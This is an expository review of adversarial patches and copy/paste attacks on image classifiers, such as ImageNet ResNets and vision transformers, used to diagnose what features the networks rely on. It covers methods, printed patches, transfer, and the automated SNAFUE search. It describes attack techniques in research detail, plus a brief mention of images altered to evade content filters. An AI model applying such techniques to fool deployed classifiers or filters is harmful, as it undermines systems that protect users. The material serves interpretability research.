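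Casper and colleagues limited patches to 1/16 of the image (56 by 56 pixels in a standard ImageNet input), with a limit of 1/8 for region attacks and generalised patches. A small patch leaves the source object in plain view, so a person would still give the image its original label. It also has less room for detail, which makes the attack harder to achieve and the pattern harder to interpret.

The distortions for patches were random colour changes, blur, noise, rotation and perspective, all of which a printed patch might undergo in front of a camera. Region attacks and generalised patches used only blur and horizontal flips, with an added penalty on the perceptual distance between the altered scene and the original.

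The auxiliary classifier was a pair of adversarially trained ResNet-50s. The group subjectively judged that robust networks gave patches that were easier to interpret. With a standard network as f′, the optimisation could lower the entropy by adding non-robust features that didn't make the patch look like anything to a person. Robust networks largely prevent this. For a similar reason, the group gave BigGAN's discriminator an even mixture of all the classes instead of a single label, so that the patch could look like a real photograph of anything.

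Each added requirement makes success less likely. A patch that must be universal, disguised and printable often fails one of the three requirements, so the attacker has to make many and pick the good ones. Casper and colleagues published their code as a single notebook, which they say can produce a first attack in under ten minutes, and they advise users to "always run multiple trials". Repeated trials are practical because the whole project took less than 400 hours of computing, mostly on graphics cards with 12 gigabytes of memory.

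The disguise terms are worth including when the goal is to demonstrate a surprising failure. They can make it harder to find out what the classifier associates with a class, because they steer the search away from anything that resembles that class. When the group used the attacks for interpretation, they left these terms out. Attacks aimed at "barbershop" then produced the stripes of a barber's pole, a reasonable thing for the classifier to have learned. Attacks aimed at "bikini" produced light-coloured skin, an association that the classifier's developers would want to know about.

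*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) later used a simpler method as the first stage of an automated search. It dropped the discriminator and the auxiliary classifier, and changed the generator's input as well as its internal activations because this gave better patches. Each patch was 64 by 64 pixels and was trained on 64 batches of 32 insertions. For testing, the patches were enlarged to 100 by 100 pixels and pasted into 256 by 256 images, covering about 15% of the area. This is more than twice the share allowed in the original method, so the two sets of success rates are not directly comparable.

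### Comparing variants on digital images

The first version of the work compared 200 feature-level patches with 200 pixel-level ones, all with random target classes. The pixel-level controls followed Brown and colleagues' method but started from a generated image, which gave them some chance of a disguise. The group trained both kinds under the same distortions. On average, the feature-level patches produced higher confidence in the target class, and the auxiliary classifier was more confident about what they showed. The second result means little, as Casper and colleagues acknowledged, because training had optimised the patches for it. The first is more interesting because restricting the search to what a generator can draw did not weaken the attack in this test, as might have been expected.

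In the 2022 version, they compared seven variants: the full method, versions that lacked one or more components, and the pixel-level control. They made 250 disguised attacks with each and averaged every patch's target confidence over 100 source images. As a rough measure of realism, they recorded how confidently Inception-v3, another ImageNet classifier, labelled each patch viewed alone. This is a fairer test than using the auxiliary classifier, because the patches had not been trained to satisfy Inception-v3, but it still substitutes a network's output for a person's judgement. The full method and the version without the discriminator produced the most realistic patches by this measure. The discriminator term may therefore contribute little, and dropping it in 2023 looks reasonable.

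For comparison, the group also pasted in natural patches of the target class, and the mean target confidence was only 0.0024. An even split among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 0.001, so a small photograph of a pufferfish, for example, hardly affects the classifier's output when something else fills most of the image. A successful adversarial patch must therefore do more than add a recognisable picture of the target. It probably contains some of the features that the classifier uses for the target, in a stronger or more concentrated form than any photograph does. This makes adversarial patches useful for finding associations, but a poor guide to how much those associations matter in ordinary use. A patch with exaggerated stripes might reach a confidence of 50% even if a real striped object has almost no effect, which is one reason to test natural images as well.

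### When the disguise fails

One of the group's patches shows a crane but targets the class "pufferfish". The classifier labels the patch a crane when it fills the whole image. But when the group printed it and photographed it beside a pair of sunglasses, the classifier labelled the scene a pufferfish. Viewed closely, the patch has colours and markings much like a pufferfish's, so the attack is less well disguised than it first seems.

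Casper and colleagues suggest that the patch exploits a size bias, in which the classifier responds to different features of the same pattern depending on its size. At full size, the fine details that identify the patch as a crane are easy to see. When it covers only a sixteenth of the image, those details fade and the coarser, pufferfish-like markings stand out.

The loss makes this quite likely, because the regulariser enlarges the patch before passing it to the auxiliary classifier, while the attack works at the small size. A pattern that resembles the target only when it is small is therefore not penalised. However, the small patch also sits next to another object, which could explain the result instead. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could show the patch on a plain background and shrink it in steps. If size is responsible, the probability should shift from crane to pufferfish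 without any other object in view. Adding the same penalty at the smaller size would then be an obvious fix.

To the extent that the patch resembles a pufferfish, it is not disguised and, as Casper and colleagues concede, arguably not adversarial. It would then show only that a pufferfish's markings count towards the classifier's "pufferfish" label. They maintain that the disguise is usually much more prominent than the target, but warn that people see resemblances more easily when they already know what to look for. A check on human perception should therefore use people who have not been told the target class. Casper and colleagues relied on their own judgement and left such a study to future work. They also admit that even the well-disguised patches tend to have the slightly unnatural shapes of generated images, so someone looking for an attack might notice them.

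### Printed patches

A pattern that works only in a digital file may depend on exact pixel values. Printing and photographing it changes its colours, sharpness, angle and lighting. To test patches under these changes, the group made 100 more of each kind and printed the ten with the highest target confidence on digital images. They photographed each one beside nine household objects that the classifier labelled correctly without a patch: a backpack, a banana, a bath towel, a lemon, a pair of jeans, a spatula, sunglasses, toilet tissue and a toaster.

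Across these 90 photographs, the feature-level patches had a mean target confidence of 0.312. That is far above what a natural picture of the target achieved on digital images, so at least some of the patterns still worked when photographed. The results were very uneven, with a standard deviation of 0.318, reflecting strong effects in some photographs and hardly any in others. The test used the best ten patches out of a hundred, so a typical patch would presumably do worse.

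The pixel-level patches did better in print, with a mean of 0.474 and a standard deviation of 0.423. This reverses the order from the digital test, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. Each patch appears in nine photographs, which are not independent of one another, so Casper and colleagues did not run a significance test. If all 90 results in each group were independent, the difference of 0.162 would be nearly three times its standard error of 0.056. If the nine photographs of a patch were no more informative than one, the standard error would be 0.167, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The true standard error lies somewhere between these two values. Either way, a patch does not have to be readable to work after being printed and photographed, since unreadable patches worked too.

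In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) studied how changes of scale affect patches in the physical world. Resizing smooths out pixel values and removes fine patterns, which weakens the attack. They grouped neighbouring pixels of similar colour into clusters during optimisation, so that the patch consisted of larger structures that resizing damages less. Penalising total variation has a similar purpose but can blur useful detail along with the noise. The group tested the patches using screens and cardboard cut-outs, which let them vary one physical condition at a time.

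The household photographs did not allow control over distance, angle or light, so they cannot show whether any of these made a patch fail. *AdvScene* (2026) argues that training under random distortions improves a patch but does not settle how to evaluate it. It reconstructs a real scene digitally, keeps one fixed patch in it, and observes the scene under controlled changes. Such a test could help with interpretation by identifying the distance at which a pattern stops working, and therefore whether the classifier depends on the pattern's fine or coarse details.

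### Transfer to another network

A patch optimised against one classifier may exploit a quirk of that classifier's weights. Casper and colleagues partly tested for this by training patches against seven networks together, then trying them on an ordinary ResNet-50 not used in training. The seven were AlexNet, VGG19, Inception-v3, DenseNet121, a vision transformer and two adversarially trained ResNet-50s. Many patches failed, but a "sizable fraction" reached a mean target confidence above 0.1 on the new network. They showed the best five of 64 for each type of patch.

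A confidence of 0.1 is low for an attack, but it is about forty times the confidence that natural patches of the target achieved in the other experiment. Because the attack targeted one class out of 1,000, this is good evidence that the patches contain something that different networks associate with that class. However, two of the training networks had the same ResNet-50 design as the new network, so the patches were not tested on an entirely new design.

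The experiment also does not show that a patch made for one network reflects the training data rather than that network's weights, because training against seven networks selects for patterns that all of them respond to. This limitation matters more for diagnosis, since a person diagnosing a network would use a patch made for that network alone. A patch that fails to transfer can still be useful, because developers need to find any odd association their network has learned, even if no other network shares it. The result of a transfer test affects whether they should describe the fault as something the training photographs encourage or as something peculiar to their model.

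### Fine-tuning the generator

Optimising δ produces one patch at a time. In 2023, Casper and colleagues introduced a variant, RFLA-Gen, that fine-tunes the generator's weights instead. Each new list of random numbers then yields a different adversarial patch, so the group could quickly produce a hundred patches at a time and keep the ten with the lowest loss. These patches looked noticeably different from those made by optimising δ, even for the same target.

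A larger sample of patches should make them easier to interpret, because a striped motif that appears in eight out of ten is less likely to be an accident of where the optimisation started. However, the patches all come from one fine-tuned network, which may produce only minor variations of a single solution. Repeating the fine-tuning from different starting points would give more independent evidence.

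*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes RFLA-Gen2, a refinement that set a new record for helping people find planted faults. Jieun Yun and teammates fine-tuned BigGAN with a loss that discourages resemblance to the target, and chose the most effective patches from several training runs. They also compared the faulty network with a clean one. If the faulty network confused two classes that the clean one kept apart, a patch that looked like one of them was a good candidate for the trigger. This comparison is sensible for a planted fault, but someone diagnosing an ordinary classifier has no clean copy.

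FEUD, another entry in the competition, made its patches readable after optimising them. It optimised each patch directly, with penalties much like those of Casper and colleagues, then used CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, to describe the result. A diffusion model, which creates pictures by removing noise step by step, redrew the patch using the description as a guide. This produced the most realistic images in the competition. With the generator method, a person interprets the same picture that fooled the classifier, but FEUD's final picture partly reflects what CLIP and the diffusion model treat as typical, so it needs another test on the classifier before anyone relies on it.

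### Attacks through newer generators

BigGAN dates from 2018, and Casper and colleagues noted that the quality of the generator limits their method. Diffusion models produce better images and can start from real photographs. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks that use diffusion models, the first was DiffAttack. It runs the denoising process in reverse to find a noisy latent from which the model would rebuild a given photograph. It then adjusts that latent with gradients from the classifier, passed back through the denoising steps. One extra loss term disrupts the connection between the image and the words that describe it, and another preserves the layout of the scene. Such an attack can alter the content of a real photograph, which the region attacks could not do.

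Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, used only the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model. The autoencoder compresses a photograph into a small latent and expands it again. They changed the latent to raise a classifier's loss, averaged over random resizing and cropping. Attacks made on a ResNet-50 changed the answer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, for 71.3% of images, compared with 49.5% for the best competing method.

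The comparison is somewhat uneven because the method enforced its nominal limit of 16/255 per pixel value only through a penalty. The average image quality that Shaar and colleagues report corresponds to a typical difference of about 20/255, so many pixels must have exceeded the limit. Part of that difference comes from the autoencoder, which alters a picture even without an attack.

The ablations help explain why transfer works. With periodic smoothing of the latent, the random transformations raised the average success rate from 82.0% to 90.3%. Without smoothing, the rate was already 96.8%, and the transformations added only 1.3 points. This fits the idea that patterns that still work after resizing and cropping are more likely to work on other networks, although the effect depends on what else constrains the attack.

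The changes are still hard to describe. They are smooth and tend to follow the main object, but they are distortions rather than recognizable objects. They were also usually noticeable, since eight participants judged only 19.0% of the altered images to be unmodified, compared with 91.5% of the originals. Shaar and colleagues computed a separate change for every image and aimed for any wrong answer. Using a generator's latent space therefore helps an attack transfer, but doesn't necessarily produce the kind of feature-level attack needed for diagnosis.

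*Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) came closer to that purpose with a newer method related to the channel attack. Its system, DETECT, uses StyleGAN, a generator in which single channels often control a recognisable attribute such as eyeglasses, lighting or hair. DETECT generates an image, uses gradients to find the channels that most affect the classifier's score, and changes them one at a time. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then identifies what changed and whether it should matter for the task. DETECT reports a feature as spurious if it should not matter but changes the score by more than a set threshold. In tests on a classifier for eyeglasses, changes to eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight lowered its confidence and sometimes reversed its answer.

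Changing one channel at a time reduces an ambiguity in earlier work, where a volcano's sky, lava and trees all changed together. StyleGAN's channels score 0.75 on a measure of how cleanly they separate attributes, compared with 0.54 for the latent space one step earlier, so some channels still change several attributes. When a channel clearly alters a relevant attribute and slightly alters another, Chen and colleagues ignore the smaller change, so they could miss a fault. Their definition of a spurious feature requires only one pair of images in which the feature has an effect. A feature that meets it can be described but may not be robust, so a researcher would still have to check it on other images.

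Among the tested classifiers, fully fine-tuned convolutional networks tended to depend on local cues, such as other traits that often appear alongside the right answer. Transformers trained with weaker supervision depended more on global cues, such as the surroundings. The two groups differ in training as well as design, so design alone may not be the cause. If this pattern holds, a small patch is better suited to the convolutional networks, and finding the transformers' faults might require an attack that alters the whole scene.

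### Patches against vision transformers

The 2022 experiments mostly used convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, which process an image by starting with small neighbourhoods of pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into square tiles, often 16 by 16 pixels, and can combine information from all of them starting in the first layer. A method developed on convolutional networks might not work on this newer design.

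Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, took a patch method designed for convolutional object detectors and adapted it to four transformers that they had fine-tuned to recognise whether an image shows a person. The patch starts from an ordinary picture, and the loss keeps it similar to that picture while lowering the probability of "person". During training, the method adds simulated creases like those in clothing, along with the usual rotations and changes of size and lighting. The patched images fooled the transformers at rates ranging from 40.04%, for a model pretrained on the large ImageNet-21k collection, to 99.97%, for one trained by the self-supervised DINO method. The rates for the other two were 66.40% and 65.17%.

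Cools and colleagues show that the technique for making patches works on transformers as well as convolutional networks. They describe this as patches transferring from convolutional networks to transformers, but the experiment does not establish that any single patch did so. They list a separate number of training steps for each transformer, which suggests that they optimised a new patch against each one. They do show one patch, made for the ImageNet-21k model, that lowered another transformer's probability of "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%, but this result is for one photograph and both models are transformers.

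The success rates are also hard to interpret because the patches measured between 30% and 60% of the image. The images were cropped around the person, so a patch could hide much of the person. In a two-class task, that may be enough to change the classifier's answer. Cools and colleagues did not test plain or random patches of the same size, and they leave this and printed patches to future work. This is less of a problem for a targeted attack among 1,000 classes, since there is no particular reason to expect that covering up a lemon would make the classifier answer "pufferfish".

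*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) uses a GAN to make targeted patches against both convolutional and transformer ImageNet classifiers, and also tests how a classifier labels each patch alone. The paper's stated motivation is that no existing framework combined targeting, realism and black-box use, although the ensemble patches of 2021 had already attempted all three, with modest success. For diagnosing a transformer, it would be more useful to optimise a small targeted patch on a convolutional network and test it unchanged on the transformer, with a natural picture of the target as the control.

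## Testing the reading with pasted natural objects

When a patch fools a classifier, the classifier may be responding to something other than the motif a person finds most obvious. Casper and colleagues therefore tested their interpretations with copy/paste attacks, in which a researcher pastes part of one natural photograph into another to cause a particular wrong answer. A photograph of a real object can contain the motif without everything else in the generated patch, so if it also fools the classifier, the motif probably mattered. Outside research, people have pasted small pictures into pornographic images to get them past content filters.

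### From a motif to a real object

For each pair of source and target classes, Casper and colleagues made several patches, region attacks and generalised patches, and trained each one to work on any image of the source class. They searched them for a motif that resembled a real object, then pasted photographs of that object into images of the source class.

In the bee and fly example, the coloured circles in the generated features suggested that a ResNet-50 would label a picture of a bee as a fly if the picture also contained colourful balls. A traffic light has coloured circles but otherwise looks nothing like an insect, so the group pasted one into a photograph of a bee. The classifier's output changed from 55% for bee to 97% for fly.

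These two figures put a lower limit on how far the scores moved. Before the traffic light was added, fly had at most the remaining 45%, so its score was at least ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.2 points below the score for bee. Afterwards, bee had at most 3%, so the fly score was at least ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.5 points above it. Adding the traffic light therefore raised the fly score by at least 3.7 points relative to the bee score. A shift of that size would make "fly" the more likely answer even for a photograph that started at 95% for bee and 5% for fly.

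That is a large effect, but the coloured circles may not have caused all of it. The pasted traffic light also added a dark casing and a hard edge around the pasted picture, and it may have covered part of the bee. The result also does not explain why the classifier would connect coloured circles with flies. The association may come from a fly's large, round, often reddish eyes, but pasting in traffic lights cannot confirm this.

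For another pair of classes, "Indian elephant" and "African elephant", the motif was the colour blue. Pasting a blue object into a picture of an Indian elephant could change the classifier's label to "African elephant". Blue does not distinguish the two species, so the classifier has presumably picked up something about the photographs. Perhaps more of the African elephants in the training set stand under an open sky, which a researcher could check by comparing the amount of blue in the two classes' training images. A colour is also a less specific motif than a traffic light. Because so many objects are blue, it is easier to find one that changes the label for some other reason.

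### Six photographs out of fifty

For these pairs, the group tried at most ten natural patches. They tested the pasted objects on 50 images of the source class and showed the six where the target confidence rose most. The average confidences they report, before and after pasting, also cover only those six images.

A patch that fooled the classifier on six images out of 50 could produce the same display as one that fooled it on all 50. Choosing the best six also inflates the average. As a hypothetical example, suppose a patch has no effect on average and the changes in confidence follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The six largest changes out of 50 would still average about 16 points. Trying several patches makes a misleading result more likely. If a useless patch has a one in ten chance of looking convincing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten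 useless patches will.

Although the displayed examples were selected, they are good evidence that such failures exist. The classifier did label that bee a fly, and small random changes are unlikely to produce a jump to 97%. But the examples don't show how common the failures are. Casper and colleagues reasonably call this part of their work a proof of concept.

The limit of ten tries does count in the group's favour, because someone who tested thousands of photographs would eventually find one that worked without understanding anything. With only ten tries, a person needs a good idea of what to try. To show how much the generated features helped, the group could have given another person ten tries without showing them the features.

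### Why the source class matters

Casper and colleagues also made features that push pictures of traffic lights towards "fly". These looked different from the features made for bees. The group did not limit themselves to ten natural patches for this pair, but still did not claim that the resulting pictures were adversarial. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, later counted the attempt as unsuccessful because the pasted patches had not made the classifier label the pictures "fly". Their automated search found successful patches for the other three pairs in the original work.

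Pasting a traffic light into a photograph of a bee can thus help make a classifier label it a fly, although a photograph of a traffic light is nowhere near being classified as a fly. An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a photograph of a bee scores 8 for bee and 7.5 for fly, a photograph of a traffic light scores 12 for traffic light and 0 for fly, and all other classes are negligible. A pasted object then adds 3 points to the fly score in both. The probability of fly rises from 38% to 92% for the bee photograph, but only to about 0.01% for the traffic light photograph. The bee photograph already contains wings, legs and a flower in the background, so a small increase in its fly score is enough to change the label.

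The starting point may not be the whole explanation, because an attack can lower its loss either by raising the target score or by lowering the scores of competing classes. Features optimised on bees may therefore lower the "bee" score as well as raise the "fly" score, while features optimised on traffic lights need to suppress a different class. Probabilities alone can't show which of these the pasted object did, but recording the two scores separately would.

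This dependence on the source class may give adversarial features an advantage over class impressions, which Casper and colleagues used as a baseline. A class impression is an image optimised from scratch to activate one class's output unit as strongly as possible, so an impression of "fly" shows what is typical of flies in general, without reference to bees. They made six impressions for each source and target class. They found limited evidence of anything like a traffic light in the impressions for "fly", and no more blue in those for "African elephant" than in those for "Indian elephant". This makes sense because impressions of similar classes are likely to share most of their features.

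The comparison is informal, because the same people made both sets of images and judged them by eye. They also knew which motifs to look for, which should have made finding them easier, so their failure to find any extra blue is fairly convincing. But the baseline tests only whether class impressions contain motifs already found with the other method. Someone who started from the impressions might have found different objects that worked just as well.

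### Earlier ways of finding an object

Other researchers had already made copy/paste attacks, finding objects to paste by studying a network's internal activations. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) ran a million training images through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They used an algorithm to arrange these lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together. They then divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell, and optimised a small picture to represent each average. They also estimated how much each average contributed to the score for each class. To compare two classes, they arranged the pictures by the difference between the two contributions.

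In the comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver", activations pictured as something round, shiny and metallic counted towards "scuba diver". They also counted strongly towards "steam locomotive", so the network seemed to use one detector for both locomotives and air tanks. Another detector seemed to respond both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the group pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified the image as "great white shark", and with a larger baseball, as "baseball".

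Noodles made the network label frying pans as woks, apparently for a different reason. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* highlights this case because noodles often appear with woks but do not make a pan a wok. A developer might fix such an association by collecting more varied photographs, but more photographs of whales might not stop the network from using the same detector for teeth and stitching.

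Carter and colleagues tested ten patches for such pairs on 1,000 training images of the source class. The patches produced the target class in about two images out of five. Even the mild selection of choosing the best corner and size for each image raised this to about one in two. The group also compared each attack with a patch of random noise to check that the attack was not just hiding the original object. According to OpenAI, the noodles worked 45% of the time and some other attacks up to 93%. These success rates are more informative than the six best images, though they come from pictures the network had trained on.

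*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) gives a logical description of each of 512 units near the output of a ResNet-18 scene classifier. Mu and Andreas marked the image regions where a unit was in the top 0.5% of its activations and compared them with regions that people had labelled "water", "blue", "house" and so on. They scored each match by dividing the area where the two sets of regions overlapped by the total area they covered together. A search then combined labels with AND, OR and NOT to raise this score. The average score was 0.059 for single labels and 0.099 for formulas with up to ten labels, so even the best descriptions leave most of the units' behaviour unexplained.

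The descriptions were still good enough to design attacks. Mu and Andreas looked for units with an odd description and a large weight towards some class. One unit that contributed to "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the classifier's answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Another unit, which contributed to "swimming hole", responded to water that was not blue. Making the water in a picture blue changed the answer to "grotto".

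Mu and Andreas tried the altered pictures on three other networks trained on the same dataset. The blue water fooled many of them, which suggests a bias in the training photographs, but the igloo did not work consistently and may exploit a quirk of one model. They also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. Very small objects did not change the original answer. Above that size, the igloo worked quite reliably, but a cradle that changed the answer for a street to "fire escape" was less reliable.

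In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) described units in sentences instead of formulas. They trained a captioning system on human descriptions of about 20,000 units, then used it to describe the units of an ImageNet ResNet-18. To find units that might cause errors, they looked for descriptions that combined very different words. One such unit responded to animals and vehicles, and strongly influenced the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". The researchers pasted objects that the unit responded to into three photographs that contained neither animals nor vehicles. When they added a military vehicle, the network classified the picture as "amphibian".

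Hernandez and colleagues present this as a vehicle causing an animal-related answer, but ImageNet's full name for the class is "amphibian, amphibious vehicle", and its pictures show vehicles. The network had confused one kind of military vehicle with another, which is unsurprising. Each of their attacks also used only one source image, as Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell point out, so the examples provide little evidence about whether an object would work on other pictures.

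Studying single units has the advantage of identifying a part of the network that may be responsible for the error. But the search starts from units that look odd, so the researcher is limited to the classes those units affect. With adversarial features, the researcher can choose both classes at the start. Activation atlases can also be used to compare two chosen classes, but they do not account for what else is in the source image.

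### A test with controls

Looking at a set of patches often doesn't show which part of them matters. In their later work, Casper and colleagues found natural patches that made the classifier label pictures of redbones as vizslas, another reddish-brown breed of dog. Several showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and any of these could have been responsible. A researcher has to change one property at a time to find out which.

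Before running the classifier, the researcher should write down the motif, the objects to paste, their size, the allowed positions and the expected effect. If the researcher wants to try several photographs and keep the best, the selection and the final test should use different source images. With ImageNet, the researcher could choose the patch using training images and then report results for all 50 validation images of the source class. A suitable measure, used in the automated study, is the share of images that the classifier assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigns to that class without it. The subtraction matters when the two classes are similar, because the classifier already mistakes some unaltered source images for the target class.

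A piece of a photograph of the target class is a useful control. In the original experiments, the group pasted these pieces into random source images, where they had almost no effect. The later study used similar classes and larger patches, and kept the best pieces after screening. These pieces had a success rate of 10.4%. By comparison, 6.9% of the unrelated natural patches that the automated search selected worked on at least half of the source images. The control therefore has to use the same source class, patch size and amount of selection as the main test.

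The following numbers are invented. A researcher predicts that brightly coloured circles make the classifier more likely to label photographs of bees as flies. Pasting in a traffic light or another object with coloured circles should raise the share of "fly" answers by at least 30 percentage points. Removing either the colour or the roundness should cut that rise by at least half. The classifier already labels three of the 50 bee photographs as flies, and it continues to do so whatever the researcher pastes in.

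| Pasted into each photograph | "Fly" answers out of 50 | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | |
| Plain grey rectangle | 5 | 4 |
| Traffic light | 24 | 42 |
| Traffic light with all its lights turned blue | 21 | 36 |
| Traffic light in shades of grey | 9 | 12 |
| Traffic light with square lights | 11 | 16 |
| Coloured buttons | 20 | 34 |
| Piece of a fly photograph | 15 | 24 |

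Covering part of the bee with a grey rectangle produces very little of the rise. Turning the lights blue hardly weakens the effect, so it does not depend on red, amber and green in particular. The grey traffic light and the one with square lights each lose more than half of the rise, as predicted. Buttons also produce the effect, so it is not limited to traffic lights. The traffic light produces a larger rise than a piece of a real fly does.

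If the grey traffic light had produced 22 "fly" labels instead of nine, the researcher would have had to drop colour from the explanation, even though the coloured traffic light would still have fooled the classifier just as often. A copy/paste attack can therefore succeed when the interpretation behind it is wrong, and only the controls would reveal the mistake.

The researcher can compare two patches image by image because every patch goes into the same 50 photographs. Suppose seven photographs become or remain "fly" with both the coloured and the grey traffic light, 17 only with the coloured one and two only with the grey one. If colour made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 17 to two would occur less than once in a thousand tests. Yet the grey version changed six answers, so it could look as convincing as the coloured one in a display of only the six most affected photographs.

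Each row of the table should average over several photographs of the object, perhaps ten. A single photograph of a traffic light might have some peculiarity of its own, and pasting it into fifty bee photographs does not correct for that. It would also help to have a few people describe the generated features independently, without knowing the target class, and to test every motif they name.

A negative result is harder to interpret because generated patches can exaggerate a motif. A pasted traffic light could fail to fool the classifier even if the coloured circles made the generated patch work. To check this, the researcher can remove the colour from the circles in the generated patch and leave the rest unchanged. If the patch still works, the circles' colour was not essential. If it stops working, the colour probably mattered, but real traffic lights may not have enough of it to fool the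 classifier.

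## Automating the search through natural images

The copy/paste tests described so far require a person to notice a motif, think of an object that shares it and find a photograph of that object. This is slow and limits the search to objects that person thinks of. In 2022, Casper and colleagues automated these steps in a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). Given a source class and a target class, SNAFUE selects ten photographs that move the classifier's output towards the target class when they are pasted into images of the source class. A person then decides what the ten photographs have in common.

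### How SNAFUE selects photographs

The method assumes that if a classifier's internal activations are similar for a generated patch and a photograph, the two will have similar effects when pasted into another image. It compares them by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that the penultimate layer produces. In ResNet-18, the smaller relative of ResNet-50 that the group attacked, each list has 512 numbers. The search has five steps:

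1. Train 30 synthetic patches with an image generator, and keep the ten that fool the classifier best.
2. Run these ten patches and a large pool of natural images through the classifier, and record the embeddings.
3. Weight the patches' embeddings to emphasise the latents that the patches share.
4. Discard every natural image for which the target is among the classifier's top ten predictions. Of the rest, take the 300 whose embeddings are most similar to that of any patch.
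5. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into all 50 validation images of the source class, and keep the ten that raise the target confidence most.

The pool holds about a quarter of a million images from ImageNet's validation set and three other collections, and they need no labels. Without the filter in step 4, the search would mostly find pictures of the target class.

The last step is necessary because the embeddings describe each patch viewed alone, while the attack uses it as a small part of another image. The generated crane that resembled a pufferfish only at a small size suggests that a classifier can respond differently to a patch in these two settings. Casper and colleagues later reported that the penultimate layer worked better than the other embeddings they tried, which makes sense because the final layer computes the class scores only from the penultimate layer's output.

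The classifier has to process the pool only once, because every attack uses the same embeddings. With one position per source image, step 5 requires 15,000 pasted images. Testing the whole pool this way would require more than 12 million for each source class. Most of the computing time goes into training the synthetic patches.

### The weighting in numbers

Ten patches that all fool the classifier may differ in many ways that have nothing to do with their success. SNAFUE therefore reduces the influence of latents that vary a lot from patch to patch. The weight of latent j is

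wⱼ = 1 − sⱼ / mⱼ, or 0 if this is negative

where mⱼ is the latent's mean over the patches and sⱼ is its standard deviation.

For example, two patches with only three latents might have the values (4, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 3). The first latent has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so its weight is 1 − 1.41/3, or about 0.53. The second latent is 1 in both patches, so its standard deviation is 0 and its weight is 1. The third latent's standard deviation, 2.12, is larger than its mean, 1.5, so its weight is 0. Multiplying by these weights turns the patches into (2.11, 1, 0) and (1.06, 1, 0).

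SNAFUE then measures the cosine similarity of two lists by multiplying their corresponding entries, adding the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists with no active latents in common. Suppose the pool contains two photographs, one of a cat, with latents (1, 2, 0), and one of a fence, with latents (1, 1, 3).

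| Similarity to | Cat | Fence |
|---|---|---|
| First patch, unweighted | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Second patch, unweighted | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| First patch, weighted | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Second patch, weighted | 0.94 | 0.43 |

Each photograph's rank depends on its highest similarity to any patch. With the weights, the cat comes first with a similarity of 0.94, against 0.43 for the fence. Without them, the fence would come first, by 0.97 to 0.65, because it shares a strong third latent with the second patch. If both patches fool the classifier, that latent is probably not the reason, since the first patch works without it.

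Casper and colleagues intended a second weight to give successful patches more influence. It runs from 0 for the patch that raises the target confidence least to 1 for the patch that raises it most. But the formula multiplies a patch's whole embedding by this weight, which does not change the embedding's direction or its cosine similarities. The only effect is to remove the least successful patch, whose embedding becomes all zeros. In the example, that would leave one patch, and the cat would still come first whichever patch remained.

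The first weight can also remove too much. If a latent has the same positive value in five of the ten patches and is zero in the other five, its standard deviation is 1.05 times its mean, so its weight is 0. If half the patches fool the classifier through one set of latents and half through another, the weighting could therefore delete both sets.

### Results on ResNet-18

The group first ran SNAFUE on the nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks they knew of: three from the work on activation atlases, three from Hernandez and colleagues, and three from the earlier work on feature-level attacks. SNAFUE found photographs that worked for all nine. Most showed features similar to the ones people had chosen, and some showed features nobody had tried. The pairs of classes came from the earlier studies, so this tested whether SNAFUE could find objects that exploit a known weakness. Three of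 the nine attacks needed to work on only one source image.

A much larger experiment covered pairs of classes that the network already tended to confuse. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, the group chose as targets the five other classes to which the network gave the most probability on that class's validation images. This produced 5,000 pairs and 50,000 selected photographs. Of these photographs, 3,451 (6.9%) raised the share of source images classified as the target by at least 50 percentage points. About one in five pairs (963 of 5,000) had at least one such photograph.

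The control patches, cut from photographs of the target class, did only slightly better, at 10.4%. Even a picture of the target usually fails as a patch, so much of SNAFUE's apparent weakness is a limit of pasting in general. SNAFUE did not find anything more powerful than the obvious choice, but its photographs are useful because they reveal associations that few people would have thought to test, such as a picture of a cat making the answer "carton" more likely.

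Measuring how much the embeddings contribute would require a different control, such as screening 300 photographs chosen at random from the pool. Some of those would probably have worked too, especially for such similar classes, where covering part of the source object may be enough to change the classification. The group also selected and scored the ten photographs on the same 50 source images, which makes the reported rates somewhat too high.

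For all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one selected photograph fooled the classifier on at least one source image. This is a weak standard, since ten photographs and 50 source images give 500 chances to succeed.

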